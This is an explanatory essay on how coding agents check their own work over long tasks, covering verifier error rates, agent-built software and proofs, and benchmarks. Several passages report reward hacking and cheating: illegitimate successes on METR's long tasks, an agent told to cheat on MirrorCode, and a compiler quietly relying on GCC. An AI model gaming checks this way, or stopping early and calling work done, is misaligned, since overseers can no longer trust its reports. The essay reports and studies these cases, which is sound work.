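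Suppose instead that the tests can never catch one in ten of the hidden mistakes, such as a rounding rule that the agent misunderstood when it wrote the invoicing program. Those mistakes accumulate, so the success rate no longer stays at 91% but again declines as the task gets longer. It falls to about a third at 10,000 steps, and the 50% horizon, which had been unlimited, drops to about 6,000 steps. That is still almost nine times what the agent could reach if it only caught mistakes immediately.

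Test suites written by language models seem to have such gaps. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) examined 14,320 tests from four models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and left unusual values and error conditions unchecked, even for simple functions. Tests written by people have the same bias.

### Retrying against a flawed verifier

An agent can also throw a failed attempt away and start again, repeating this until the verifier accepts something. If the verifier never accepts wrong work, patience is enough. Otherwise, let π be the share of attempts that are right, *t* the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, its false acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that accepted work is right is

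$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The chance that an accepted attempt is right doesn't depend on how many attempts the agent can make. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 67% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts one after about four attempts on average, and 85% of those it accepts are right, even if the agent could make a million attempts.

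| Attempts that are right | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 5% | 85% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 90% |
| 30% | 67% | 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 67% | 5% | 41% |

Cutting false acceptances from 5% to 1% helps more here than eliminating every false rejection. The last row is worrying for ambitious tasks, because a verifier that is fairly trustworthy on work the agent can often do is wrong more often than right when it accepts work the agent can rarely do.

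Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on short Python problems. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each of a range of models on one benchmark, and 50 on another. They used the problems' original, rather thin tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the original tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited retries.

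Stroebl and colleagues also considered a penalty for accepting wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, even with no penalty for computation. With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero. More attempts can do harm because the problems differ in difficulty. The agent solves the easy ones in the first few tries, and the programs that pass the verifier after that are mostly for problems like those in the last row of the table.

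Later work has mostly added detail to this theory. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) works out how far retrying falls short, given the verifier's error rates and the range of answers the model can produce. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between weak models and false acceptances on three sets of programming problems. It also accounts for the possibility that a verifier repeats its errors, in which case having it check again helps little.

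The limit doesn't apply to proof checkers, because they don't accept invalid proofs. People wrote the tests in the 2024 experiments, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes them. They expected that model-written tests could make things worse by also rejecting correct solutions, which their own verifiers didn't do.

False rejections mostly waste time, provided that some correct work eventually passes. They may also be easier to find than false acceptances. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of verifiers built for reviving old software. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work. All but one were at first blamed on the model. The imbalance may partly reflect how people look for such defects, since a rejection prompts someone to investigate and an acceptance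 usually doesn't.

Wrong acceptances also compound over a long project. If an agent builds ten components, and each passes a verifier that is right 85% of the time when it accepts, the chance that all ten are correct is about 20%. VerifierBench, by Yin and colleagues, tests how well agents write verifiers, and small differences in the rates it measures would matter a great deal over ten components.

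The limit applies to a fixed verifier, though. An agent that adds tests as it works can lower *f* if the new tests catch mistakes that the old ones missed.

### Shared blind spots

One obvious way to lower *f* is to use two verifiers and accept only what both accept. If each accepts 67% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, the reliability of accepted work rises from 85% to almost 99%. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 85%. The benefit of a second verifier therefore depends largely on independence, which programmers argued about long before language models.

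Some engineers of safety-critical systems in the 1970s and 1980s proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by majority vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all of the programs on a million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

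Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with the roughly 127 that independent failures would have produced, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make similar mistakes, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

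Advocates of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The experiment covered one small program written by students. Its original conclusion was only that voting improves reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently, so voting may still help.

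In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same specification with 23 models and three programming languages. 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from a single error in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

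Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound programs outvote. When two programs in a group of three had the geometric error, the vote was wrong on about 419 inputs, the same number as for one such program on its own.

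An agent that writes both the work and the tests is in a worse position than these separate programmers, because its context already contains its own mistakes when it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write short programs, kept the faulty ones, and asked the same models for tests. The tests caught 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after its own faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason first didn't help, and showing it the faulty code in a fresh conversation reduced the share of faults caught about as much as continuing the original conversation did.

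Both figures are low partly because the researchers left out easily found faults and used small or cheap models, but the direction was the same for all five. It helps to write the tests before the code, or to have them written by an agent that hasn't seen the code. This removes one source of shared error, but not a misreading that the description itself makes likely, like the one about rounding in the invoicing example.

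### Greenblatt's forecast

In the April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that publicly available models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on easily verified software tasks that need few new ideas, if they could spend about as much as a human would cost. That was roughly 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas Greenblatt had earlier expected it to be about four times as long. Greenblatt forecast that at the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. The evidence included Greenblatt's own trials of large projects.

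Greenblatt's main reason for expecting horizons on these tasks to grow ever faster is error recovery. Once an agent can notice and fix most of its own mistakes, each doubling of the horizon takes less improvement than the one before. The two-state model behaves this way. Suppose work breaks unnoticed in 1% of steps. The 50% horizon is 69 steps with no later repair, 92 steps if the agent finds old mistakes at a rate of 0.5% per step, and 156 steps at 0.9%. At 1% the horizon has no limit, because the agent repairs work as fast as it breaks it. An observer tracking the horizon would see slow growth and then suddenly very rapid growth, even though the agent's skill at repair had improved steadily.

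Easy verification helps during training, when developers can train models on tasks that a program can score, and during the work itself, when the agent can check its own output. Greenblatt thinks checking during the work matters more, since agents seem to do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only their developers can check in training. That supports the broader claim about agents writing their own verifiers, though it is one researcher's impression. Greenblatt also doubts that prompting agents to write tests would close most of the gap on METR's tasks, where other weaknesses hold them back. Some software, such as systems in which many computers must coordinate, is hard to build by small corrections even when it is easy to check.

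A high success rate is much harder to reach than an even chance, and the two-state model shows one reason. With *a* at 0.001 and *b* at 0.01, the 50% horizon is unlimited, but the 95% horizon is 72 steps because success levels off at about 91%. Greenblatt instead attributes the gap to differences between tasks. An agent might write adequate tests for four tasks in five and finish those at any length, while on the rest its tests miss something important and it fails once the task gets long. Its 50% horizon would then be unlimited, but its 90% horizon would be the length at which it still finishes half of the difficult tasks, perhaps an afternoon. More attempts wouldn't help much, because the failures come from the task rather than from bad luck.

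The forecast gap between the 50% and 90% horizons is larger than either of Ord's curves would give. If the 50% horizon is two years, or about 4,000 working hours, a constant failure rate puts the 90% horizon at about 600 hours and Hamilton's curve puts it at about 170. A 90% horizon of hours or days would require tasks to differ from one another even more than METR's do. That seems plausible for a category as loose as "easy to verify", but then a firm with one particular program to replace can learn rather little from the headline figure of years or decades.

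### Whether a long task is many short ones

One reply to Greenblatt is that agents do well on these huge tasks because the tasks can be split into small pieces. For example, when rebuilding a program with the original and existing tests available, a worker can pick one failing test, see what the original does, write that piece, and rerun the tests to make sure nothing else broke. Many programmers could finish the job this way even if each stayed only a few days and understood little of the whole. They would presumably make many errors in behavior the tests don't cover and write code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly what agents do.

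On this view, a task is better measured by the shortest stint that would be enough if an unlimited supply of people took turns at it. Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that agents that appear to have a horizon of many months have one of a few days or a week by that measure. But he also points out that the original claim was about agents on a limited budget, and that an agent able to make progress in week-long pieces could still do a lot of real work.

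Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) argues more generally that longer work is easier to divide. Several people couldn't share the repair of one failing test, because each action depends on the last. A day's work on a small game is hard to divide because the game's rules and graphics keep affecting each other. But teams split up month-long projects all the time, and they practically have to split up a project of several years. If this pattern always held, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work could keep making progress on a project of any size. The author doubts that it does, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

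Dividing a project into parts also doesn't remove the need for a verifier. If a project has 100 parts and each accepted part has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 37%. If each has an 85% chance, it is about one in ten million. Small parts are easier to check, but somebody has to keep checking them after they are joined. The same tests also let a worker who knows little about the project change it safely.

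The two explanations predict different results for tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide. Greenblatt's agents got much less far on one task of roughly this sort, improving an AI research result that was already well optimised, than on large software projects. That fits the reply, but the task also needed new ideas, so the agents may have been held back by a lack of ideas rather than by the difficulty of dividing the work. The invoicing program can be partly divided. One agent could take discounts, another credit notes and a third the printed page, and each could test its own part against the old program. But the rounding rule affects all three parts, so the code from an agent working only on credit notes could pass every test that agent had written and still refund a cent more than the customer had paid.

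## Reports of projects that ran for days or weeks

In 2026, several engineers and companies set teams of agents to work for days on one large project and published accounts of it. The table compares five of these projects. In the best-documented ones, the main check on the work either existed before the agents started or came from a person who kept improving it.

| Project | Agents | Running time | Result | Main check on the work |
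|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (February) | 16 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines, able to compile Linux | Existing test suites and an established compiler |
| Web browser (January) | Hundreds | Close to a week | Over a million lines | A judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue |
| Operating system (November) | Over 1,000 | Eight days | A prototype that starts on a laptop | Agents tested and reviewed the code, but who wrote the tests is unclear |
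| Fermat's Last Theorem (September) | Many | 11 days | A formal proof of 13.4 million lines | The Lean proof checker |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (November) | 1,000 | 30 hours | A complete formal proof | The Lean proof checker |

### A C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch, with the aim of compiling Linux. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness that was little more than an endless loop. In each session, an agent chose a task and wrote a file claiming it, so that no other agent would start on it. It then did the work, merged the result into the shared code and ended the session, and the loop started a new one with an empty context window. No agent directed the others, and none had internet access.

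Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of 100,000 lines, or one line for every 1,400 tokens they wrote, so most of those tokens must have gone into reasoning, commands and code that they later replaced. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, and large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

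The agents wrote the compiler, but a person put together the verifier. Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' working environment, including the tests. This meant finding good compiler test suites, writing scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and watching for the agents' mistakes and adding tests to catch them. Carlini writes that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect.

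While there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, the agents could easily share the work by each taking a different failing test. But compiling Linux was one huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini got round this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the harness could move some of those files over to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. If one file in 1,000 is bad and each round eliminates half the suspects, ten rounds are enough to find it. This let the agents work on different faults in different files. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that failed together although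 each worked alone.

A person noticed that the agents were stuck and set up GCC to be used this way, though an agent could in principle have thought of it.

Near the end, the agents often broke an existing feature when they added a new one. Carlini responded with automatic tests of each change and stricter rules to keep out changes that broke working code. Carlini also tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. This is evidence that a good verifier isn't enough, since the tests were good at revealing damage but the model often couldn't repair one part without breaking another. The two-state model of the previous section doesn't account for this, because it assumes that repairs never break anything else. Carlini judged that the project had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities.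 That limit depends on the model. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

The compiler is weakest on qualities that pass-or-fail tests measure poorly. Carlini asked for a compiler that produces fast programs, but even with every optimisation turned on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with none. The compiler's own code is reasonable but far below what an expert would write. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, which Carlini describes as cheating. That stage needs code that fits in 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version takes over 60. A test that only checked whether Linux starts would not detect the use of GCC.

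### A web browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, had tried a bigger project in January, building a web browser from scratch. Its agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week, according to Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, although the project appears there under the heading "Running for weeks".

They also used far more computation than the compiler's agents did. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes Cursor's account of hundreds of agents running at once and trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is nearly 500 times what the compiler took, and would cost over $9 million at the compiler's average price of about $9 per million. The actual cost could be much lower, because AI companies charge far less for text that a model has recently processed. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, this discount cuts the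 price from $8 to 20 cents per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

*Towards self-driving codebases* recounts that Cursor first tried a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it. The company had more success when it divided the agents into roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task and finished it without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor found that this solved most of its coordination problems.

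The judge was a loose verifier. It decided whether the project needed another cycle, which is much easier than establishing that a web page looks right. A stricter check could use existing browsers as reference programs, since they can display the same pages. It would have to allow for harmless differences, because two good browsers can draw the same letter with slightly different pixels.

Willison had recently predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor's project makes an earlier date more plausible, but its million lines of code only show how much the agents wrote, not how well the browser displays pages.

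### An operating system

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it announced that the model had produced a working operating system. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that the model started from an empty folder and coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days. An Anthropic engineer set the task, and CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) reports that people took no further part in the development. The system boots on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core program that manages the machine), drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

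The compiler project's 16 agents cost about $90 each per day. At that rate, a thousand agents would have cost around $700,000 over eight days. This estimate is very rough because the thousand agents used a different model and may not all have been running at once.

It isn't clear who wrote the operating system's tests. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes the agents as writing, testing and reviewing the code. Anthropic's product page describes Fable 5.2 as testing its own work as it goes and, on long runs, building controls and flagging results that don't reproduce, but this is a general description that doesn't mention the operating system. Agents probably wrote many of the tests, since people did so little of the work, but the engineer may also have supplied some or pointed the agents to an existing system for comparison. The project would be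 much stronger evidence that agents can write their own verifiers if Anthropic published the tests and explained where they came from.

A demonstration that the system starts and its windows open can't rule out a fault that loses one file in a million, or a security hole in the network driver. CNews noted that Anthropic had released neither the source code nor an installer, so outsiders couldn't judge the quality or security of the code. Anthropic calls the system a prototype.

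The source of the checks is much clearer in a similar project. Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes a kernel that one coding agent wrote in eleven days. A human set the architecture, milestones, acceptance criteria and stopping points, and the agent wrote the code, ran it, diagnosed the faults and revised it. The kernel can run selected unmodified Linux programs and start the standard system software of Rocky Linux 10.

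Those Linux programs are a good check because other people wrote them for a different kernel, so the agent's misunderstandings aren't built into them. Kurtzer still calls Ginux a research prototype, with narrow hardware support and no independent security audit.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The strongest verifier in any of these projects was the Lean proof checker. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first complete proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. This is slow work for people. Thomas Hales's project to formalise a proof about the densest way to stack spheres ran from 2003 to 2014, as Bailey recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

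In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The agents used an internal research model, and people gave only occasional high-level guidance, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant for a five-year project on the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that the proof checks. Compiling the code let him confirm this without reading its 13.4 million lines, though it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

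Because Lean checks every step of a proof, people who don't trust one another can divide the work. Bailey quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a Lean project with more than 20 contributors. Tao didn't need to check their proofs line by line.

Agents can divide the work in the same way. Anthropic's agents proved about 30,300 separate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. With so little human input, they must have written most of these intermediate statements themselves, which is close to writing their own tests. If an agent misstated a theorem, either it could not be proved or it failed to support the next one. If it was proved and did support the next one, the error was harmless because Lean still checked every step. Software lacks this protection, so an agent working on the compiler could break an old feature and the error would go undetected unless a test covered it.

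Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that the first run with many agents stalled because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a tool from outside collaborators that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. According to TechRadar, the earlier attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. Lean was available throughout, so a sound verifier was not enough by itself, and the agents also needed a way to keep track of what they had done and what remained.

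### What a proof checker leaves to people

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should, and a mistake there can be hard to spot. Suppose an agent wants to prove that the invoicing program never refunds more than the customer paid. It might write the requirement as

$$\text{paid} - \text{refunded} \geq 0$$

with both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) of cents. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 100 − 150 equals 0. The requirement is therefore true of every program, including one that refunds 150 cents on a one-dollar purchase. Lean would rightly accept a very short proof, and the firm would have no assurance about its refunds. The agent should have written "refunded ≤ paid", which looks like the same requirement to anyone who doesn't know how Lean subtracts.

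Fermat's theorem was easy to state correctly because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already contained the statement. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved that same statement. Without this kind of check, an agent could prove a slightly easier theorem under the same name, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part, which Lean allows. Buzzard said that the finished proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

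Readers can trust the final theorem without checking the thousands of definitions inside the proof. Even if the agents had defined some advanced object wrongly, the theorem would hold as long as they reached the correct final statement by valid steps. But a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result elsewhere does need the definitions behind it to be right. Buzzard believes that formal proofs written by AI are now robust enough to build on.

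Buzzard also noticed that the agents' argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. This leaves no gap, because four mathematicians had already formalised a proof for the odd primes below 37. But someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the agents' main argument might not have noticed that the theorem also depended on this earlier work.

The guarantee also depends on the checker having no bugs. Mereja mentions a bug that, in the summer of 2026, briefly let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers.

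In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a second formalisation of Fermat's theorem, which took 30 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents converted an existing proof into a form a computer can check. Punto Informatico reports that the agents needed minimal human intervention. The run was about nine times as fast as the September run. However, the September code was public by then, so the comparison is fair only if the later agents worked without it.

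The number of agents seems to have mattered a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 35% on Anthropic's benchmark version of the task at the largest team size, up from 21% for the best earlier Claude model. The team of 1,000 then completed the whole proof. A reader who knew only about the 30-hour run would probably overestimate how reliably the model can do this.

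The agents formalised existing mathematics. Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and he thinks the formalisation just follows the early literature. The agents had thousands of pages of reasoning to translate and a checker that could test every line of the translation, whereas an agent replacing the invoicing program has far less to work from.

### Greenblatt's trials

Ryan Greenblatt's trials of large software projects, which informed the forecast in the previous section, had more mixed results. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but they were poor at prioritizing and tended to stop early.

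A test suite can help keep an agent from stopping early, but it helps much less with setting priorities. On the invoicing job, an agent could spend two days perfecting the layout of a credit note that the firm issues twice a year before adding the second currency, and every test it had written would pass. To prevent this, someone at the firm would have to rank the requirements first, or the agent would have to find out from past invoices which ones customers depend on.

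The figure of 3 to 12 months is also an estimate of how long people would have taken, and it includes a judgment about how much of the work was useful. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree by a factor of two. Benchmarks such as MirrorCode depend less on such judgments because they grade the finished program with fixed tests.

### How often it works

One success is enough to show that something is possible. The compiler and the September proof are particularly good evidence because outsiders can examine and run their code, which they can't do with Anthropic's operating system.

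It is much harder to learn from such reports how often agents succeed, because people choose which projects to write about after they know how those projects turned out. Suppose a company tries 20 projects, and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

This company would probably have a success to announce, and its announcement might look just like one from a company whose agents succeed nine times in ten. Readers could tell the two apart only if they knew about the other 19 projects, or if someone chose the tasks before finding out which ones the agents can finish.

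Some reports describe failures, such as Cursor's attempts with a single agent, Anthropic's stalled run on Fermat's theorem, and the compilers written by earlier Claude models. A later attempt at each project succeeded, which was a reason to write about the earlier failures. Projects that never worked are less likely to be reported, especially by companies that sell agents.

The reports also can't include errors that the tests missed and nobody has found yet. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. Carlini writes that when an autonomous system's tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, and that this is rarely true.

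## Benchmarks of long software tasks

The makers of a benchmark choose its tasks before they know which ones an agent can finish, and failures count in the score. This avoids the main weakness of project reports. But it is hard to find tasks that are long enough. By early 2026, the best agents could finish nearly everything in METR's collection. Newer benchmarks have longer tasks, but only some give agents tests to work with.

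### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

METR's current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent six times on every task. Reviewers check the runs that look like reward hacking and correct their scores before METR fits a curve of agent success against the time humans take on the tasks.

A 50% time horizon can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This fits Greenblatt's explanation that whether a model fails depends largely on the particular task.

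As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, down from METR's first estimate of about 14.5 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May, METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It listed no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result is disputed, gives no 80% horizon.

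METR's fitted trend shows models' time horizons doubling about every 129 days since 2023. If that rate continued after Opus 4.6, the best models would have had horizons of more than 50 hours by December 2026, but METR's tasks can't show whether they did.

To locate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. Without enough of them, METR has to extend the curve beyond the tasks it has.

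A simplified example shows how badly this can go. Suppose an agent completes 16 of 20 tasks that take a person eight hours, and the collection has nothing longer. Suppose also that the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, at the low end of what METR found for 2025 models. The curve then reduces to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{h}{t}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task and *h* the 50% horizon. Sixteen successes give odds of four to one and a horizon of 32 hours. One more success would raise it to 45 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 24. If the 50% horizon were six times the 80% horizon instead, the original 16 successes would give 48 hours. METR's real fit also uses shorter tasks, but they add little information when the agent nearly always completes them.

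Scoring is also less reliable on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks over eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the successes accepted by automatic scoring to be illegitimate.

Another way to test longer work is to limit the agent's time rather than measure how long a person takes. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark from September 2026 with 34 tasks, five runs per task and up to 20 hours for each run. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another language, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather-forecasting model. According to Backlist, FrontierSWE's makers announced that Claude Fable 5 worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks. This is some evidence that agents can do useful work overnight on varied projects. But FrontierSWE's main score is an average of partial scores, which can't be converted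 into a time horizon and doesn't show how much the agents relied on tests.

### MirrorCode

In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to rebuild one of 25 command-line programs, which range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptographic tools. It gets the documentation, example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with the research group Epoch AI. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June.

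Epoch AI gives the agent a tool that scores the current version of its program on the example tests without ending the session. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, taken from the original project's test suite, real-world data, and cases written with help from language models. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. A task counts as solved only if the new program prints exactly what the original prints on every test, including the hidden ones.

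On the invoicing job, this would be like giving the agent the old program and several hundred sample orders with their correct invoices. If one order had two 50-cent lines, a program that rounded the tax on the sum would fail that test, and the agent would know to look at the rounding.

An agent can't pass by secretly calling the original, because scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't have it. Epoch AI also explicitly told an agent to cheat, and no attempt succeeded against the current version.

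The Decoder reports that in the June results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs, but none solved any of the large ones. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the makers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

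Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. By that estimate, the agent was roughly 6 to 49 times as fast and cost between $0.37 and $3.14 for each hour an engineer would have spent. The range is wide because Epoch AI estimated the engineer's time instead of measuring it.

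Strictly speaking, gotree doesn't count as solved. According to a note in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair for a research tool. In an invoicing program, the seriousness of a single failure would depend on which invoice the agent got wrong and how many customers received one like it.

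The 19-day run was on one of the largest programs and cost $2,600. It lasted 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much. The run shows that an agent can keep working for 19 days without human help, but it evidently didn't end in a complete rebuild, since no model had solved a large program by June.

Scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard aren't comparable with the June scores because the set-up is different. The current leaderboard includes only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, and make three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The June results covered all 25 programs and had no time limit. Agents rebuilt the small and medium programs in six languages, with a budget of 1 billion tokens.

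Dropping the small programs can lower an agent's score substantially. An agent that could rebuild all ten small programs and four of the other 15 would score 56% if every program counted equally, but only 27% on the medium and large ones. The larger budget tends to raise scores, at least for medium programs, while the seven-day limit rules out another 19-day run. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

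Memorisation could also inflate the scores, because most of the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. When Epoch AI screened for this, it found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results, but it can't rule out some effect. The scores may therefore carry over less well to a firm's own invoicing program, whose code has never been public.

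### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of whether agents can check their own work, because its agents never see any of the tests. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. As in MirrorCode, the agent gets a copy of the original program to run and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agent has to decide which inputs to try, compare its program with the original, and judge when the two match.

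Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Each attempt could last up to six hours and 1,000 steps, but agents ended 98.1% of attempts themselves before reaching either limit. Running Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed any file after creating it.

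Yang and colleagues think the early stopping shows that the limits didn't hold the models back. The early stopping also suggests that the agents were bad at noticing how much work remained. An agent in MirrorCode can see that 80 example tests are still failing, while one in ProgramBench has to find the differences itself. If it tries a few ordinary commands and they all match, it can easily conclude that it has finished.

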